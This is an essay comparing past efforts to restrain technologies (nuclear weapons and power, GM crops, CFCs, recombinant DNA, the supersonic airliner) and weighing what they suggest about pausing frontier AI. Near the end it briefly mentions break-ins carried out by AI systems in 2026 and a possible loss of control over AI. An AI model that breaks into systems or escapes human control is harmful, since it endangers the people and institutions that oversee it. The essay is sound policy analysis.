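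Wittner gives the antinuclear movement most of the credit for ending the nuclear arms race. Reagan had opposed every arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. But in the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western movement and adopted several of their ideas. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, which was roughly what Forsberg had asked for. This sequence suggests that the movement had an effect, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing by then, which would have ended the arms race even without the protests.

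Knopf makes a narrower claim than Wittner, with better support. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) statistically analysed American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest significantly influenced them. The Reagan administration had meant to delay talks until it had modernised its arsenal, but under pressure from the Freeze it met the Soviets sooner and hurried to prepare its own proposals. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) adds that protesters had little influence over the terms once serious negotiations began. Knopf took part in the Freeze as a student, which makes this more modest verdict somewhat more credible.

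Some of the pressure reached the White House through Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, the first talks made no progress, and members with Freeze supporters in their districts demanded that the White House show some.

The critics' best evidence is the treaty. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's history *Dreams for a Decade*, objects that Reagan rejected what the Freeze wanted. His administration held throughout to the "zero option", which would eliminate intermediate-range missiles rather than freeze them. It also stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe and then traded them away for the Soviet ones. Bromley and Rosenberg, in *After Exterminism*, point out that the missiles were removed only after the protesters had lost politically in every European country concerned, and that the Soviet Union took the initiative. The Hoover Institution's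 *Reagan's Plan* argues that Reagan's strategy was to rearm first and negotiate afterwards, and that he had been describing it since long before the marches.

Yet protest may have contributed to the zero option. Demonstrations in the autumn of 1981 drew 300,000 people in Bonn and 250,000 in London, according to Air University's *Dreams for a Decade*, another review of Freeman's book. Reagan announced the zero option that November. An article in The Nation says that reluctant American officials accepted it because it was popular and gave them an answer to the demand for disarmament, and that they expected the Soviet leaders to refuse. The Soviet leaders did refuse, until Gorbachev accepted it. If this account is right, protesters influenced the terms, though in a way nobody had planned.

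The share of Americans who wanted more military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. It is hard to tell how much of this drop the Freeze campaign caused, because spending had risen steeply by then, and someone who thought the country now had enough missiles would have changed their answer even without the campaign.

Some treaty would probably have come in the late 1980s anyway, since Gorbachev wanted one badly and Reagan disliked nuclear weapons. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, thinks it makes little sense to credit either the movement or the diplomats with the victory. The campaign can most safely claim credit for the earlier start to talks. It may even have been lucky to lose on its main demand, because a freeze in 1982 would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe and left the Soviet ones in place, giving the United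 States less to trade.

The gains didn't last, either. The United States has since abandoned the INF Treaty and arms talks have largely stalled, according to the sociologist David Meyer's *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026).

### The same protests against nuclear power, with different results

Nuclear power offered households the prospect of cheap electricity and, after the 1973 oil shock, offered governments a potential alternative to imported fuel. France and West Germany both planned large nuclear programmes. France imported 75% of its energy and West Germany 58%, according to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*.

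The first opponents were often farmers and other residents near a proposed site. Environmentalists and students joined them, and the campaigns used much the same methods everywhere: site occupations, court cases and mass demonstrations. In 1975 winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-western Germany, which the utility never built. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook in New Hampshire. One of the two reactors there opened in 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt, and the other was abandoned half-built. Also in 1977, a police grenade killed a demonstrator at Creys-Malville in France, and the state finished the reactor.

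The best-known explanation for such differences comes from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared four democracies on how easily outsiders can influence a decision and how well the government can carry out its decisions.

| | Government can carry out its plans | Government struggles to carry out its plans |
|---|---|---|
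| Outsiders have easy access | Sweden | United States |
| Outsiders have little access | France | West Germany |

In Sweden, critics of nuclear power worked through the political parties. The Centre Party opposed nuclear power, its leader became prime minister in 1976, and the government could carry out a new policy once the parties agreed on it. American critics also had many ways to influence decisions, including licensing hearings, courts, Congress and the states. But power was so divided that they could delay a plant more easily than they could change energy policy.

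All the large West German parties supported nuclear power at first, so opponents turned to occupying sites. They found that regional governments and courts could delay a programme the national government wanted. In France, the state owned the utility and controlled licensing centrally, and it kept building reactors until they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

Kitschelt also distinguishes three kinds of success. A procedural gain is a right to take part, such as through a public hearing. A substantive gain is a change in the policy itself, and a structural gain is a change in the political system, as when German activists helped found the Green party. A movement can win many procedural gains but few substantive ones. In the 1980s, for example, French Socialists let local communities hold referendums on nuclear projects, but regional bodies could overrule the results.

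Lawsuits achieved less than campaigners hoped. Kitschelt knew of no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear plant's licence. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* reports that French opponents also sued often, but the French nuclear programme continued. In countries where lawsuits had an effect, it was mainly because they caused expensive delays. A hypothetical utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest would pay $200 million for each year a finished plant stood idle.

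Kitschelt disputes the idea that the differences come from energy supplies rather than politics. One theory held that governments protect nuclear power more firmly in countries that lack strong oil companies. That fits France and the United States, but he replies that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

Four countries is a small sample, however, and most later studies reused it. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 countries and found that institutions, public opinion and splits among political leaders all mattered. It concluded that earlier work had exaggerated the role of institutions by leaving out the other two. Kolb also argues that it's easier to prevent a country from adopting nuclear power than to make it give nuclear power up. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, campaigns began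 before anyone had invested much in reactors, and none of these countries ever built a nuclear power plant. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* also finds that neither public opposition nor large protests were enough to change policy.

### Austria's referendum

Austria is the main exception to the rule about starting early. By 1978 it had a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and the government was ready to switch it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky held a referendum on opening it that November, expecting to win, but about 50.5% voted no. The margin was some 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and the plant never opened.

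Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power a reason to vote against it. Kolb thinks earlier studies neglected this kind of split among leaders. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election.

The opponents won because the vote bound the government in practice, though not in law, and because an opposition party wanted the chancellor to lose. They did not win by outspending or outnumbering the industry. If either condition had been missing, Zwentendorf would very likely have run for decades.

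### Rising costs and accidents

Nuclear power in the United States was in trouble regardless of the protests. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. After 1973, demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and new orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

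Protest was at most one of several causes of the decline of nuclear power in the United States. It may have raised construction costs, since hearings and lawsuits caused delays, and public worry encouraged regulators to demand expensive changes to half-built plants. But utilities also managed many projects badly, and nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Some scholars have doubted that protest reduced nuclear programmes at all. Kolb attributes this doubt to earlier studies paying too little attention to how the change came about.

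Accidents changed policy most in countries that already had an anti-nuclear movement. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost at once and closed the last of the rest in 2023. Germany had a Green party, decades of organised opposition and an earlier phase-out law to return to. France, with far more reactors, closed two in the following ten years. Such wins did not always last. After the Three Mile Island accident, Swedes voted in 1980 for a gradual phase-out, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. By 2010 Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors, and parliament dropped the policy.

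### GM crops and the supermarket shelf

The first GM crops offered the most to farmers and seed companies. Scientists had engineered the crops to resist insects or survive a weedkiller. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. The crops offered shoppers little beyond slightly cheaper food, so shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the European campaign, together with consumer groups, religious groups and small farmers. They had little success before 1996. That March, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". This made Europeans distrust official promises about food, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. American GM soybeans began arriving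 the same year, mixed with ordinary ones. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) why campaigners did so well with supermarkets. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many of them under the chain's own name, and the chains competed for shoppers' trust. Suppose that GM ingredients save a chain £1 million a year, but that 1% of its customers, who spend £100 million, will go elsewhere to avoid them. At a profit margin of 5%, the chain loses £5 million to save £1 million. The other 99% may not care at all. (The figures are invented.)

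Once one chain advertised that it was free of GM ingredients, its rivals faced that loss too. The frozen-food chain Iceland did so first, in March 1998, and the other large British supermarkets had followed by spring 1999. British shoppers had not always objected to GM food. When two chains began selling clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, it sold well at first.

Some activists also tore up experimental fields, often at night, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops for a market that was closing.

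At the time, new GM crops in the European Union needed approval from a large majority of member states, so a minority of governments could block them across the EU. The EU stopped approving new crops after 1998, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block any more until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. This is called a de facto moratorium because no law imposed a ban. It ended in May 2004, when the EU allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn under new labelling rules. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade law.

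By then it hardly mattered to the campaigners, because supermarkets still didn't want GM products. In 2018, European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Part of this would have happened without a campaign. The public in the five blocking countries had been unusually wary of GM food before 1996, Green parties had joined several governments, and mad cow disease arose independently of the campaign. Stricter labels were likely anyway. The supermarkets' removal of GM products is harder to explain without the campaign, because they had been selling them without trouble until activists turned up.

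### Why the United States went the other way

American regulators settled the main questions before the public was paying attention. In 1986 the government decided to regulate GM products under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most GM foods like any others and require no special label. Critics had few later decisions to contest. Farmers took up the new seeds quickly and soon had an interest in defending them.

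Schurman and Munro also point to differences between the American and European food industries. American shoppers bought more national brands and fewer supermarket own brands, so campaigners could not change the supply by shaming a few retailers. Nor had a crisis like mad cow disease damaged Americans' trust in food regulators.

American activists did succeed when a large buyer had something to lose. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, stopped selling its insect-resistant potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers refused to buy them. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat that many American and Canadian farmers opposed because they feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

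### Harrison's lessons for AI campaigners

In 2023, Charlie Harrison studied the European campaign against GM crops to find out whether protest could bring about a temporary American halt to the most advanced AI development. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the subject and surveyed six historians. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history.

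The hopeful lessons are that small protests can be enough to change policy and that a rich industry can lose. Harrison found no GM protest of the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, yet policy changed within about three years. An event that the technology didn't cause can still turn the public against it, as mad cow disease did with GM crops. Harrison advises campaigners to blame particular companies for an injustice and talk less about probabilities of extinction, and he suggests an alliance with artists whose work AI companies have used. He warns against sabotaging chip supplies, because the movement would probably lose support and governments would probably respond harshly.

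Harrison thought a quick American halt to AI development was unlikely, mainly for political reasons. Green parties in government had put the GM campaign's demands into European law, but AI campaigners had no such allies to push for a pause.

Two of Harrison's supporting arguments are now dated. Harrison judged that AI companies were spending less on influence than the biotechnology industry had, which spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. AI political committees have since spent about $79 million on a single round of congressional elections. Harrison also doubted that pressure on customers would work, because developers were losing money and not seeking short-term profit. Frontier developers now depend on thousands of large business customers, who might be easier to reach than the public. But a supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary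 soya at little cost, whereas a company that has built its work around an AI model would lose much more by dropping it.

### What the victories cost

A campaign can achieve its goal and leave people worse off. Germany's nuclear closures are the best-measured example. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors shut after 2011 had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the extra air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year.

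At that rate, four years of replacement coal would kill more people than the 4,000 deaths that the Chernobyl Forum, a UN-backed expert group, expected among those most exposed to the 1986 accident. The true rate may be lower. The 2019 draft put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, but the version published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to €8 billion. It still concluded that the closures were worthwhile only for someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents.

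The move away from nuclear power also harmed the climate. Austria built a coal plant a few kilometres from its idle nuclear reactor. Kharecha and Sato (2019) calculated that if Germany and Japan had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power between 2011 and 2017, they would have prevented about 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which is roughly what Germany emits in three years.

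Defenders of the German movement reply that it also pushed for the early subsidies that helped make solar power cheap around the world. That benefit could be very large, but Germany could have subsidised solar panels and closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones. Nobody can identify which people the coal smoke killed, so neither politicians nor campaigners have had to account for their deaths.

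The case against the GM campaign rests partly on evidence that the crops are safe and useful. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in poor countries. European fears also influenced decisions elsewhere. Zambia refused American GM maize during a food crisis in 2002, partly out of concern about the maize's health effects and about Zambian exports to Europe.

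The most bitter argument is over Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors announced the rice in 2000. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India alone.

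That estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from about 2002 and that opposition stopped them. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this. The early rice contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders then struggled for years to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. Activists wrecked a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but the leading version of the rice had disappointing results in other trials. Strict rules for GM crops, which campaigners had fought for, probably also slowed the work, but no one has shown by how much.

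The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit after Greenpeace and a farmers' group filed a petition arguing that nobody had shown the rice to be safe. Campaigners are easier to hold responsible for this delay than for the delay of the first twenty years, because by 2024 farmers had a finished crop to plant. Vitamin capsules and fortified food can prevent some of the harm the delay causes.

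## Which past restraint on technology most resembles AI?

Nuclear technology is probably the closest match to AI among technologies that people have deliberately restrained. Governments want both for military reasons, and both could cause a catastrophe. But investors expect far more profit from AI than nuclear power ever made. Mass protest mattered less in three other cases, where the restraint came mostly from companies, scientists or legislators.

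### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. These gases aren't toxic and hardly react with anything, so they seemed ideal. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃), the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

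Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more people get skin cancer.

American shoppers reacted before their government did. They cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. Chemical companies fought wider limits. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. When estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

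In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The next year DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs. Its executives said they were following the science, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on profit and on the company's fear of stricter American rules. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) estimated that alternatives could be available in volume in roughly five years, given the right incentives.

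Buyers could easily absorb the higher price. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or 3%. (The figures are invented.)

Scientific evidence also influenced DuPont. Its researchers ran models in 1986 and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. By March 1988 the company had a commercial plan for ending all CFC production, and it announced that it would do so less than a week after a study showed that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere.

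The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Poorer countries got more time and, later, money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the cuts were worth to the United States:

| | Benefit to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | Cost to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | Ozone lost by 2050 (%) | Ozone lost by 2100 (%) |
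|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 15.7 | 50 |
| US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4 | 49 |
| Countries join the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

In Olson's terms, the United States' own share of the benefit was about 65 times the cost, so acting made sense even if every other country free rode. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165, which nobody can forecast precisely, but the United States would still have come out ahead even if the agency had exaggerated the benefit fiftyfold.

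Acting alone would mainly have delayed the harm, as the last column shows. The treaty was necessary because other countries' emissions were growing and some of their governments saw less to gain. Britain, where the chemical company ICI had a lot of influence, wanted to wait for more evidence.

Governments have since replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. If current policies continue, ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

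Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont and the environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Such a coalition can form when a rule would help some producers more than others, as safety rules might help Anthropic against its large rivals. But DuPont had a more profitable product to sell once CFCs were gone, whereas a developer that stopped building frontier models would have no such replacement. American leaders also eventually accepted the science. A White House study found that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, which settled an argument inside the Reagan administration. President Trump, by contrast, has called the fears about AI a hoax.

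### The scientists who paused their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 American researchers could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some scientists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already put off an experiment of the last kind.

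*Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* quotes a claim that scientists universally observed the moratorium. This can only be true of open research, because at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with a few lawyers and some journalists. They decided that most research on recombinant DNA could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant.

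The scientists who observed the pause gave up little. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and came before anyone had a product to sell. The scientists also knew one another and depended on the same few funders and journals. The danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years, so no one can know whether the pause prevented an accident. Today's AI developers have tried to slow down under much harder conditions, because they have customers and investors waiting.

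Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, didn't think scientists should decide among themselves how to handle the risks of recombinant DNA research. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for moderately risky experiments, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month halt, later extended it, and appointed a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. After months of hearing from both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council passed a law to that effect in February 1977.

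Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the local rules didn't keep them away. The episode also shows that ordinary citizens can reach a sensible decision on a technical question if they have the time and the evidence.

### Congress and the supersonic airliner

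In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing one, Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on another. The government chose Boeing's design, the 2707, and agreed to pay most of the cost of the prototypes.

The plane's main problem was its noise. A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing more than 1,200 booms in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with the booms. If airlines could fly at full speed only over oceans, they would need far fewer supersonic planes. Boeing was also struggling with the design, and its costs kept rising.

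Supporters warned that cancelling the plane would cost jobs and hand the market to foreign manufacturers. President Nixon and the unions whose members would build it wanted to continue the project. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it, and some economists doubted that it would ever pay. In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 203 to stop the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46.

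America's rivals finished their supersonic airliners but gained little. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet airliner carried passengers for about seven months. Congress had good reasons to suspect that these planes would bring no real benefit, and that falling behind would therefore do little harm. The potential gains from AI are much larger, so the same argument that restraint lets foreign rivals get ahead is harder to dismiss.

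Congress could also stop the airliner by refusing to fund it. The programme needed new public money each year, so its opponents had to win only one funding vote, and legislative deadlock would also have ended it. AI developers raise their own money, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them, and deadlock allows them to continue.

### How AI compares

The table compares each technology as it stood when people were deciding whether to restrain it. The entries are judgements, and the nuclear column combines power stations and weapons, which differ a great deal.

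| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Recombinant DNA | US supersonic airliner | Nuclear technology | GM crops | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | Low; higher for substitutes | Distant | Doubtful | Moderate for power | High for seed companies | Very high |
| Military value | Low | Some, for biological weapons | Low | Very high for weapons | Very low | High |
| Number of producers | A few large companies | Many laboratories | One, plus two foreign projects | Few states; more utilities | A few seed companies | A handful |
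| Visibility of harm | High after 1985 | Low | High | High after accidents | Low | High for hacking; low for most other harms |
| Substitutes | Ready in about five years | Safer experiments | Ordinary jets | Other fuels for power; none for weapons | Ordinary crops | Existing or specialised AI |
| Ease of checking compliance | Fairly easy | Hard | Very easy | Fairly easy for reactors; harder for weapons | Fairly easy | Hard |

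AI scores worst on expected profit. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product worldwide and a small part of DuPont's business. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, and it sells little besides AI. AI also makes money sooner than nuclear power did. A reader quoted in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes it harder to persuade politicians to regulate AI strictly.

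AI's military value is almost as serious an obstacle. Countries could give up CFCs without weakening their armed forces, but an AI that finds flaws in software is useful to any army or spy agency. Of the technologies in the table, only nuclear weapons have greater military value. Governments have limited the number and testing of these weapons, but few countries have given up the ones they had.

The small number of producers is the feature of AI that most favors restraint. A government that wants to restrain frontier AI has to deal with only a handful of companies, most of them American, whereas the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments depended on the cooperation of laboratories worldwide. This advantage will shrink if cheaper chips or better methods let many more developers build dangerous systems.

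The ozone hole made the harm from CFCs visible and frightened people while most of the damage was still preventable. The break-ins by AI systems in the summer of 2026 may have had a similar effect, but a loss of control over AI might not be visible until it was too late to reverse.

Nothing else can do everything a frontier model can, but if developers paused work on stronger models, customers could keep using the current ones as substitutes. Specialised systems could also go on forecasting storms or designing medicines. People would still have to wait for improvements, and that loss could be large.

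Compliance with limits on AI is hard to check because much of the work happens inside computers that look alike from outside. Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that a nuclear power plant under construction is obvious early on, but a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Cheating on CFC limits can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, where emissions then dropped. This monitoring has to be maintained, and the World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

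Korzekwa raises another problem, which the table omits. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that most operators obey removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that worked as well as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

### Harrison's six case studies

In *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?* (2023), Harrison also looked for precedents beyond GM crops. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had argued that general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity always spread in the end. Harrison objects that even a short delay could matter, and that AI differs from those technologies because huge companies caught up in a rivalry between states are building it, whereas individual tinkerers developed electricity.

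Harrison's framework compares technologies on two sets of questions. The first covers what drives development: who is doing it, and what scientific, strategic, commercial and public value they expect. The second covers the reasons for restraint, such as whether people fear a catastrophe and whether an accident has already given them a warning. Harrison then chose six cases in which campaigners had been active and estimated how many percentage points the campaigners had added to the chance of each outcome.

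| Case | Outcome | Estimated effect of campaigning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Harvard's SCoPEx experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| | Britain's SPICE experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet weapons | 5–15 |
| | Sweden abandons its weapons programme | 1–15 |
| | Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| | Arms treaties follow | 5–15 |
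| Fossil fuels | Britain adopts tougher climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany closes its reactors | 10–30 |
| CFCs | Countries ban some uses in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| | International rules tighten from 1990 | 1–10 |
| GM crops | Europe stops approving new crops | 30–50 |

The geoengineering experiments were early steps towards cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, objected to a test flight Harvard had planned in Sweden, and Harvard put it on hold about a month later. Harrison thinks that universities give way to such pressure more easily than companies do, and that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities led the research.

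These estimates are educated guesses, and Harrison reports spending only two to four hours on each case. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, noticed that the original definition of protest's effect treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, and Harrison corrected it. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 40% to 60%, its effect was 20 points, but the original definition would have given 60 (100 minus 40). The essay also gives roughly $3.5 trillion as the benefit to the United States of carrying out the Montreal Protocol without other countries, but that figure is for worldwide participation.

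Harrison compared these industries with the AI companies of 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $5 billion. After its first day of trading in 2026, it was worth 350 times as much.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that spread better than those nobody built. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) lists dozens of possible cases. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped pursuing weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust.

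Maas adds that people tend to misread such cases afterwards by assuming that the abandoned project could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to finish it. In some cases officials did think the technology was useless or too expensive, but in others they acted because of treaties, public pressure, bureaucratic rivalry or concern about the risks.

Some of the examples are weak evidence. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the short range of the batteries alone could explain it. Maas doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy. Past restraint was more likely when a project had a long and uncertain path to success, made no money along the way and belonged to a single institution, and AI largely lacks these features.

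AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

- Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary experiments.
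- Some countries have forgone nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives that cleaner air could have saved.
- Vaccine researchers could have infected volunteers with Covid-19 on purpose to get results sooner. AI Impacts puts the value lost by not doing so at $1 trillion or more.

AI Impacts also lists CFCs, GM crops, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction as cases it considers plausible but has not investigated.

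Korzekwa, who works at AI Impacts, gives the best reason to doubt these examples. Society stood to gain enormously, but it isn't clear that anyone who could have acted would have been able to keep much of the gain. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker that finished a month earlier might not have sold many more doses. It is much easier to give up $1 trillion that would have gone to other people than $10 billion of your own. AI companies can charge for their product, so they face a stronger temptation than anyone in these three cases.

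### Famous successes, bad investments and railways

All three collections start from cases of restraint, so they can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Suppose campaigners oppose 100 technologies and stop 10 of them. A study of those 10 might find that every campaign had a simple message and broad alliances, but many of the 90 failed campaigns might have had them too. Failed attempts are easy to find. In 1919 American horse traders and their allies founded the Horse Association of America to defend the horse against the tractor. It lobbied officials and distributed a million copies of its publications a year, but farmers bought tractors anyway. In the 16th century, the governor of Mecca also had no lasting success against coffee.

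The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because historians can easily miss a campaign that stopped a technology early. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The cases therefore show that restraint is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is for AI.

Restraint is informative only if someone gave up a technology worth having. The supersonic airliner might have failed without any opposition, which is partly why Harrison leaves it out of the six cases. American plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions also ended mainly because they cost too much and had no commercial future. By that test, GM crops in Europe are better evidence than the airliner, because farmers elsewhere made money from them for decades.

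Mikhail Samin, another of Harrison's readers, argues that AI is more like the railways than like CFCs. He says that none of the industries in Harrison's cases stood to make enough money to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't see any of the technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thinks policymakers would treat AI like CFCs only if there were a clear scientific consensus that it threatens human survival. His claim about competitiveness is too strong for nuclear weapons, and AI companies have not spent close to tens of billions on politics so far. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol without full scientific agreement. Researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and the strongest evidence against CFCs came shortly afterwards.

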